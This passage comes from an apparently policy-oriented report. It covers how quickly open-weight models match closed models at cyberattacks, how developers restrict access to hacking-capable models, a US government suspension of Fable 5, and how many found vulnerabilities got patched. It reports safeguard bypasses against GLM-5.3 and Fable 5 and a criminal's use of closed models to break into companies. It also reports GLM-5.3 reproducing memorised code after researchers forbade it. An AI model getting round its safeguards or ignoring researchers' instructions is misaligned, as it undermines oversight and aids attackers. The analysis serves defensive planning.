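| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three harder ranges | 4 months to release, 5 to the weights |

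### Forecasts by developers and governments

A developer can also say when it expects others to catch up. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

On 29 September, Anthropic's own researchers, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived, and gave GLM-5.3 as the example. This doesn't strictly refute the company's June forecast, which was about many companies. But defenders need to know when attackers will first have such a model, and anyone who planned around December would have been about three months late. Anthropic also has an interest in both statements, because a short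 deadline makes Glasswing look urgent and a dangerous rival makes Anthropic's caution look wise.

In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep the capability away from attackers. He agreed, because he thought open-weight models had closed the gap. That was premature in June, when GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. The warning gives organisations a reason to prepare now, but it gives no date, so it can't help a developer choose how long defenders should have the capability first.

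### Weaker models with better tools

Both methods leave out the tooling that people use with a model in practice. Tooling is software that divides up the job, runs other programs for the model, checks its findings and restarts it when it fails. With good tooling, a weaker model may do what a stronger one does unaided, so attackers may not need to wait for a model as strong as the defenders'.

According to Axios, the security company Aisle claimed in June that its agent system already outperformed Mythos in several tests. SecureWorld's *Alert* said that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. Security companies have products to sell and choose their own tests, so I would not use such claims to estimate when attackers will have the same capability.

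Still, the idea is sound for some kinds of work. By AISI's figures, V4-Pro cost $0.28 for a task on which Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could make 44 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If each attempt had only a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 44 would be about 90%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, that a hard task costs no more than an easy one, and that the attacker can tell a success from a failure, which is fairly easy when success means crashing a program.

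These assumptions fit long attacks poorly. If a model stalls after step 11 because it can't do step 12, another 43 attempts will probably stall there too. Better tooling therefore seems likely to bring forward the date when attackers can find flaws by more than the date when they can take over a whole network. Nobody has measured either shift well. Closed models also improve with better tooling, so a fair comparison has to give open and closed models the same tools.

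Saxe argues that one criminal could manage a team of AI agents through the stages of a break-in and step in when they got stuck. He considers GLM-5.2 good enough for this, although it could not finish AISI's range alone.

### A forecast checked against GLM-5.3

AISI's range of four to seven months, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, runs from 7 August to 7 November.

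Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It kept the underlying model of GLM-5.2 from two months earlier and changed only the post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. "Scaling post-training is all we did", the company wrote, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). As part of this, Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it work on cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

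Z.ai's model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities. Two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored lower. Z.ai attributed its two-week delay to the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. It used the time to test and strengthen the safeguards while its partners worked with the model in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and listed more than 2,400 flaws that it said its models had found.

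Baptista and Chen reported that the safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. The licence lets anyone use and alter all 320 billion of the model's weights. When Fasano and colleagues tried simple ways around the safeguards in simulated tests, they succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time.

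Landolt and colleagues assumed that the share of patched systems rises by 11 percentage points a week. At that rate, even if every partner had shipped its patches on the first day, only 22% of systems would have had them when the weights came out two weeks later.

Attackers could run GLM-5.3 from about the end of August, early in the forecast period. It is less clear whether they then had the same capability as Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without help. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) supports this for the Firefox browser, where GLM-5.3 built working attacks from published fixes. But if Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted back from the model's release, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

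GLM-5.3's results on longer attacks also suggest that it had not fully caught up with closed models. The security company Irregular ran it through 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models beginning with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

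Attackers had the April level of skill at long attacks once Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. This assumes that Mythos 5 is at least as capable as its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which seems safe. The forecast of August to November was therefore about right, since attackers gained that level of skill at writing exploits near the start of the period and at long attacks near the end.

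This estimate would have been harder to get right in April, when AISI's only figure was the 2025 lag of six to ten months. That lag gives a range of October 2026 to February 2027, and a planner who used it would have missed GLM-5.3 by more than a month.

The 24-week window that Landolt and colleagues favoured would have run from 7 April to 22 September. GLM-5.3's weights came out after about 20 weeks, so the last few weeks of the window would have given little protection to a defender worried about exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro's came out after about 30 weeks, so a defender worried mainly about long, unaided intrusions would still have had about six weeks left when the window closed.

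### How one model can be level and half a year behind

GLM-5.3 beat the best closed models Z.ai tested on CyberGym but was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index. Both results can be correct, because CyberGym covers a narrower skill, and a strength in one area counts for less in an aggregate index. CyberGym tests finding flaws, which Z.ai had trained the model to do. On ExploitBench, where a model has to build the exploit, GLM-5.3 scored below both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Z.ai's own tests.

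Memory may also have helped. CyberGym uses known vulnerabilities, so a model may have seen the code in training. In a separate test, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they reviewed, according to Pogorelec. The model reproduced remembered code even when the researchers forbade it. Remembering the original code helps a model spot what someone has changed, but not a flaw that has been there from the start. Closed models also relied on memory in Irregular's tests, so it inflates their scores too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

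A benchmark can also hide how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones when scores approach its ceiling. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that using one fixed set to compare models over time is a mistake. Suppose, with invented scores, that the best closed models of February, May and August get 80%, 83% and 84% on an ageing test. An open-weight model that gets 84% matches the August model and appears to have no lag. On a harder test, the same closed models might get 20%, 40% and 60%, and the open-weight model 25%, only slightly ahead of the February model.

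CyberGym gives the maintainer of a code library some evidence of when criminals will be able to search it for vulnerabilities. The long scenarios are more useful to a hospital worried about an intruder moving through its network.

### Errors in the lag

Public benchmarks probably make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private tests. If that held for hacking, CAISI's four-month estimate would become nearly eight months, since its two main cyber benchmarks are public. But the comparison was not specific to hacking, so I would use it to move the latest date in a forecast back, but not the earliest. CAISI saw a similar pattern in software engineering. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but the model did significantly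 worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that CAISI wrote.

Weak elicitation of open-weight models has the opposite effect, making the gap look larger than it is. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by adjusting its instructions and tools. AISI made no special effort to do this for the open-weight models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. *How far behind are open models* adds that testers who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company may get a degraded version, which also inflates the gap. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

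The estimate also depends on which dates are used. Counting from a closed model's public release understates how long rivals take to reproduce its capability, because the model exists before its developer announces it. Mythos Preview was already finding flaws in March. In August, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", its highest rating for hacking capability. OpenAI later confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, after delaying parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it improved the safeguards. The count should end when the rival model's weights are available. For GLM-5.3, using the announcement date instead would have shortened the estimate by two weeks.

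Progress also comes in jumps, which is the hardest of these problems to correct for. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster projection.

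The difference in skill can grow even if the lag stays constant. If task length doubles every eight months, a lag of four to seven months means that the closed model can handle tasks 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the open-weight model can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the ratio is 1.8 to 2.8. AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag could not predict whether open-weight developers would repeat the spring jump, because it had measured the lag against closed models from before that jump. The Kimi result suggests that Moonshot did repeat it, after the usual lag.

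The lag may change again. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that Chinese developers lack the most advanced chips and the data to compete at the frontier, which would lengthen the lag. However, Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months without training a new base model, which suggests the lag could shorten. Epoch AI's measurements of the average lag in general ability have changed only a little. The lag was about three months in October 2025, according to *Open-weight models*, and four months in May 2026, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026).

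### How far the closed models moved meanwhile

By the time attackers reached the April level, the best closed models were well beyond it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. In AISI's tests, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls, and the designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

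| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer.

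The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. But other tests also showed a large improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on its long scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, so its average success rate on those 13 can't have been above 23%.

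Each jump of this kind gives defenders a new head start. Defenders with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra can look for flaws that Kimi K3.1 Pro would miss, but people who were never selected for access can now find any flaw that Mythos Preview could find in April.

### A procedure for making a forecast

The steps below use a hypothetical example, in which a developer gives defenders a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November 2026.

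1. **Name the skill and the attacker.** "Mythos-level" is too vague to test. "Break into a hardened company network without human help" is better. Decide also whether the attacker can rent servers. One limited to a home computer may have to wait longer, although Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.
2. **Start counting when defenders get access.** In the example this is 18 November.
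3. **Take the shortest and longest lags from recent tests.** Give more weight to tests that resemble the attack. For long attacks these run from four months, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, to about eight, for GLM-5.3 in Irregular's scenarios. Adding them gives 18 March to 18 July 2027.
4. **Adjust each end separately.** Move the early end forward if better tooling, or a model slightly below the target, would be enough for the attacker. One month is a guess, but it's better than zero, and it gives 18 February. Move the late end back if the lags come from public benchmarks. These come from private scenarios and ranges, so July can stay.
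5. **Check for releases that developers have already announced.** Use the date on which the weights will be available. If a company has promised a strong enough model for January, the early end becomes January.
6. **Report the whole range and redo it after every major open-weight release.** Here it runs from mid-February to mid-July 2027, or 13 to 35 weeks after defenders got the model. A 24-week window would end in early May, near the middle of that range, so there is a substantial chance that attackers would catch up before it closed.

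## Deciding who gets access and when to widen it

Whether a head start helps depends on who has the model during it. If the recipients write only a small share of the software that attackers target, most flaws stay unfixed. But with too many recipients, one of them may let attackers get the model early.

### Three degrees of restriction

Toby Shevlane, who studies AI governance, set out the basic design in *Structured access* (2022). The developer keeps the model closed and limits what people can do with it. Anthropic and OpenAI work this way, but Z.ai gave up that control when it published GLM-5.3's weights.

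Structured access doesn't specify who the users should be. Under a related strategy, differential access, the developer gives defenders more access than other users. How strict the developer should be depends on how dangerous the model is.

| Approach | When it fits | Who gets the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The risk is low, or open-weight models can already do the same | Anyone, with extra help for defenders who would be slow to adopt it | Attackers get it too |
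| Manage access | The risk is moderate or high, but many defenders need the model | Users who pass identity checks, with permissions that fit their work | Checks are costly and slow down adoption |
| Deny by default | The model could give attackers something like a state's hacking power | A few organisations, under strict vetting and constant monitoring | Most defenders get no direct benefit |

The developer also has to judge each defender by how much damage a break-in would do and how well the defender could use and protect the model. A large cloud provider rates highly on both. A hospital is just as important to protect, but it may have nobody who can check the model's findings or keep the account secure, so giving it direct access might create a new weak point. The hospital would do better to have a specialist firm test its systems with the model, or to buy a security product that includes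 the model.

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter approach, in which developers keep attack-capable AI agents inside audited cyber ranges and use what the agents learn to build separate, purely defensive ones. They think defenders need the attacking agents because only such agents can show at scale how a real attacker would proceed. They also call for benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack, since developers can't judge the risk of an agent whose skills they haven't measured.

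This plan is attractive because the offensive model never leaves the range, but a purely defensive agent may not be possible. The same general improvements made Mythos Preview better at writing both exploits and patches, so an agent good enough to repair difficult flaws may also be good enough to exploit them.

### What the programmes require

Glasswing initially denied access by default. Anthropic chose partners based on how much harm an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group of about 150 partners that it announced in June added more organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model.

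At first Anthropic also required partners to keep their discoveries confidential. Critics objected that this left smaller organisations exposed, and Anthropic relaxed the rule in May, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Partners can now share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public if they follow responsible disclosure norms (Quartz, 2026). The change matters most for shared code, where a flaw that one partner finds may also be in the products of many firms outside the programme.

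In October Anthropic opened a second route to models of this class. Its Cyber Verification Program had until then given vetted customers looser safeguards on weaker models. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), set up three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
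- **Red Team Access** adds exploit development and authorised break-in tests. Only organisations can apply, and no more than 75 people in each can use it. The target for a decision is two weeks, though heavy demand has made reviews slower.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. The limit is 25 people, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

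Higher tiers require more evidence. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must prove that it has a security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and supply evidence of the team's skill, such as certifications or a redacted report. It must also attest that it runs background checks, uses company-controlled devices and limits outgoing network traffic. Glasswing's existing members move into the Specialized tier without applying again.

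OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks, and Red gives them models that OpenAI has trained for security work. For OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company counted how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
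|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, the barrier between Blue and Red matters most. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refuses. The figures measure how often the models comply more than how skilled they are. On a separate OpenAI test of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

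In November OpenAI gave a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of Red customers first and said the rest would get it over the following weeks, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* makes every Red organisation eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber but sets a further requirement for GPT-6 Cyber. Shao adds that, through its Fairwind Program, Google now offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

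| Programme | Recipients | Vetting | Monitoring | Rule for widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing | About 50 organisations in April; about 150 more from June, in over 15 countries | Anthropic selects by potential harm; the June group had to meet security requirements | Not set out in the June announcement | No dates; infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety testers come next |
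| Cyber Verification Program | Organisations; individuals in the lowest tier only | Identity check, then evidence that rises with the tier | Anthropic keeps data by default and people review automated flags | Anyone eligible can apply; US government involved in the top tier |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations and individuals | Identity check and legal attestations | OpenAI monitors use; individuals need hardware security keys | Open to applications |
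| Daybreak Red, with GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users doing advanced security work | As for Blue, plus separate approval | As for Blue | Open to applications |
| Daybreak Red, with GPT-6 Cyber | A small group of Red customers at first | A further requirement | As for Blue | All Red customers over the following weeks |

Neither company has tied wider access to a measured event, such as an open-weight model reaching a certain score. Outsiders therefore can't predict when access will widen, or tell afterwards whether either company kept to its plan.

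### Coverage against leaks

Each new recipient can fix more software but is also one more place from which access could leak. The following calculation is illustrative, because nobody has published a reliable leak rate. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance of a leak each month, independently of the others. Then for n organisations over m months:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.999^(n × m)

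| Organisations | Chance of a leak within six months | Average head start, if a leak ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26% | 5.2 months |
| 200 | 70% | 3.5 months |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 1.0 month |

Even very reliable partners pose a high combined risk when there are enough of them. To admit 200 organisations at the same total risk as 50, the developer would have to cut each one's monthly chance of a leak from 0.1% to 0.025%. Admitting some of them later also lowers the risk. If 50 organisations start and another 150 join after two months, roughly as in Glasswing, the chance of a leak within six months is 59% at the 0.1% monthly rate.

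Whether the extra risk is worth taking depends on how much harm the newcomers' fixes would prevent. Suppose all the fixes the head start could produce would prevent 100 units of harm, with the first 50 organisations accounting for 60 of them and the next 150 for 20. Admitting the 150 at the start prevents 20 more units of harm but raises the chance of a leak by 44 percentage points. That is worthwhile only if a leak would cause less than about 45 units of harm (20 ÷ 0.44). This calculation supports a short list when a few companies write most of the critical software, and a long one when that software is spread across many.

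The calculation probably exaggerates the danger of lasting proliferation. Partners use these models through the developer's service, so a leak at a partner would usually mean a stolen login or an employee who lends out access. The developer can notice this and cut off the access. To steal the weights, thieves have to break into the developer or the company that hosts the model, and that risk barely depends on the number of customers.

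The assumption that organisations carry equal, independent risks is also wrong, in ways a developer can use. A company with 1,000 people on the model has more logins to steal than one with 25. If the risk depends more on the number of people than on the number of organisations, lowering the limit per organisation from 75 users to 25 cuts it about as much as removing two thirds of the organisations. But organisations can also share weaknesses, and a flaw in one login system that many partners rely on could expose all of them at once.

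### Who is left out

In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members. At the leak rate assumed above, 100,000 recipients would produce about 100 leaks a month, so a developer can't include everyone by expanding a programme like Glasswing and has to give most of them something less than the full model.

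In August, Anthropic put Mythos 5 into its own code-scanning service and started working with security companies to build it into their products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when a user can direct the model, and much lower when the user receives only a particular output, such as a patch or an alert. OpenAI has a similar scheme for companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

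This is probably the best route for hospitals and utilities, which already buy security products and seldom write their own software. They still have to afford the product and install the fixes. Sending only results doesn't remove the risk of misuse, because a detailed list of vulnerabilities is useful to a criminal. The provider therefore has to make sure that customers scan only code they are entitled to scan.

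Volunteer maintainers of open-source software can now apply for Defense Access as individuals, but they need a paid plan. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations through Glasswing and has since promised $35 million in model credits to organisations that help maintainers. The credits pay for more scanning and more draft patches, but they don't give volunteers more time to review the results. Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them.

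Small security firms can also struggle to qualify for Red Team Access. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must have been in business for at least a year, have at least two certified testers, publish information about its services and document recent client work. These requirements sensibly keep out criminals using a new company name, but they also keep out honest new firms.

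A defender's location can also count against it. The 150 or so organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, so most countries probably had none in that group. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons an applicant might not get access, including the local legal environment and the risk that someone diverts the capability or compels the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

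A well-run electricity company can improve its login security but can't change its country's laws. It still benefits when Microsoft or the Linux developers fix software it uses. It doesn't benefit in this way when the software is written only by local firms, as with a national tax system or a regional hospital's records, because none of the listed partners has a reason to examine that code.

### Two arguments against restriction

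The most direct argument for wider access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) is that defenders would gain more from it than attackers. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Skilled attackers have less to gain from AI because they can already break into almost any organisation by ordinary means. He also expects attackers to mostly avoid closed models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them, and use open-weight models instead. He concludes that developers should make advanced cyber skills widely available in closed models, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, because he considers dependence on Chinese ones the greater danger.

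His assumption about monitoring is the weak point. Uren describes a man in Ethiopia who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The man was not especially skilled, and he left his CV on the machine he attacked from. The two models flagged only ten of his requests over more than 1,000 sessions. So at least one attacker relied on closed models, and monitoring at the time did little to stop him. If a developer had offered Mythos Preview on the same terms, the attacker would have had a much better tool.

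Safeguards have improved since then, and Anthropic's policy has moved some way towards Saxe's. A researcher who passes an identity check can now get Mythos 5.2 for defensive work within days. The remaining dispute is mainly about the identity check. Honest users lose some time and privacy, but the developer knows whom to cut off and can make it harder for that person to return under another name.

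Uren argues that restriction is already pointless. Routine hacking no longer needs the best models, he writes, and the Ethiopian attacker could now get the same help from a model that runs on his own computer. A developer also can't tell an authorised test from a crime without knowing the user's intent. He therefore wants governments to spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and companies' systems, to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 at home.

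But Uren's evidence is about routine break-ins, whereas the restricted programmes exist mainly to control the discovery and exploitation of new flaws. He concedes that the open-weight model he discusses, Kimi 2.5, was worse at this. A restriction that eventually fails can still protect people for several months, and a head start is meant to do no more than that. In June, when Uren was writing, attackers still had to wait about two months for GLM-5.3's weights and until November for Kimi K3.1 Pro's. His argument is a good reason to end a restriction once attackers have an equivalent model, but it doesn't show that the developer was wrong to impose one.

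### When to widen

A leak does less harm as attackers get closer to catching up. If a developer expects an equivalent open-weight model in six months, defenders could lose six months of head start from a leak today, but they would lose at most a month if it expects one next month. Newly admitted defenders can still fix flaws in that month, before attackers catch up. The developer should therefore admit more defenders as the expected date approaches. It should not wait until that date, because vetting, scanning and patching take time.

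In the calculation above, admitting 150 more organisations was worthwhile only if a leak would do less than 45 units of harm. Suppose that a leak with six months left would do 90 units of harm, and that this falls at a constant rate to zero. With three months left, a leak would do 45 units of harm, and the 150 newcomers would have only half as long to leak, so they would add about 31 percentage points to the risk instead of 44. The expected harm from admitting them would fall from about 40 units to 14. If they could still complete fixes worth more than 14 of their original 20 units, the developer should let them in. If they need the full six months to patch anything, it should have admitted them earlier or sent them finished patches.

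When existing partners have found more vulnerabilities than they can fix, further scanning by them adds little. It is then more useful to give access to organisations that maintain other software or can help write patches.

Better safeguards can also justify widening access, because they reduce what a dishonest user can do. Anthropic said in June that this was its condition for releasing Mythos-level skills to everyone. But only the developer can easily judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. It could make its decision easier to check by announcing in advance the test the safeguards must pass and a date by which it will review access even if nothing else has changed. Z.ai at least gave a date when it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks.

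### How the US government became a gatekeeper

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that set up a 30-day review in which developers could let national security agencies examine their most capable cyber models. The review was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

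A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was released to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government used export controls to direct Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The voluntary review did not allow the government to do this.

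Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

Most of what is public about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its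 smallest. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. But the government had reason to worry about any bypass, because only safeguards separated the public version from the restricted one, which was the same model.

The suspension ended in stages. In a letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. These first partners were all US organisations, so defenders elsewhere waited longer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear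 which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreign nationals, and described the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment.

For 18 days, nationality mattered more than whether someone was a defender. The ban covered a foreign engineer at a Glasswing partner but not an American with no role in security, although in practice both lost access. Anthropic kept its other models running, so partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview. The episode still showed that when access depends on one company's servers, a government can end it for everyone in an afternoon.

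Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a model, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and transparent process. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has started drafting a scale for rating such bypasses. The draft scale rates a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would need to use it, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first criterion. An agreed scale would give governments a threshold for intervening, though the companies drafting it also sell or use the models.

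Government officials soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Axios reported that OpenAI at first gave the model only to a small set of approved customers. Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards so that the agencies could test both before a broad release.

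The White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking skills by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers and defenders outside the process therefore couldn't know what result would lead officials to ask for a delay. The review is also not entirely voluntary in practice, because the same government recently shut down a model by letter.

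In September, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House wanted American officials to review OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models before the UK's AI Security Institute could test them. The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and published the results in December. Delaying its tests would matter well beyond Britain, because they are among the few independent measurements of how far attackers' models lag behind.

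## Counting the vulnerabilities fixed during the head start

A head start is useful only if it leads to installed patches, no matter who receives the model. The fullest public record of the steps from finding a vulnerability to fixing it comes from the scan of open-source software that Anthropic runs alongside Glasswing.

### From 23,019 findings to 75 patches

By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic published these counts that day:

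| Stage | Count | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of any severity | 23,019 | |
| High or critical, in the model's estimate | 6,202 | The model rated them medium or low |
| Assessed by a person | 1,752 | Reviewers had not reached them |
| Valid | 1,587 | Reviewers rejected them |
| Still high or critical after review | 1,094 | Reviewers lowered the rating |
| High or critical, and reported to maintainers | 530 | Most were waiting for someone to report them |
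| Patched | 75 | Maintainers had not fixed them, or had fixed them silently |

Most of the severe findings were still waiting for review. A reviewer has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and check that no fix exists already. Anthropic's staff and the six security firms it engaged had assessed 28% of the severe findings, leaving 4,450. If those were as accurate as the ones already reviewed, about 2,800 of them would be real and severe.

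Far fewer findings dropped out because the model was wrong. Reviewers rejected 165 and downgraded another 493. Anthropic uses "valid" broadly, though, to include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because normal use of the program never reaches the faulty code.

The 530 reported flaws did not all come from the 1,094, because some maintainers had asked for everything Mythos Preview found, without waiting for review. The model rated 175 of the flaws sent to these maintainers as high or critical. Anthropic or its partners had reported the other 355 or so severe flaws after review. Another 827 were confirmed but still unreported, because each needs a careful write-up and many maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

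Of the 530, maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic said that it was still early in the 90 days it allows, and that it had probably missed some patches because maintainers don't always announce them. It also conceded that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. It put the average time to patch a severe flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it will rise as the other 455 are patched.

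Anthropic expected its findings to include nearly 3,900 real, severe flaws in all. Maintainers had therefore patched about 2% of them.

Even those 75 patches may not have reached users. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project has fixed it, whether or not anyone has installed the fix. Some fixes never get into the version people use. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses "backport gaps", where a project has fixed its main development code but not a released version.

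### Why the later counts disagree

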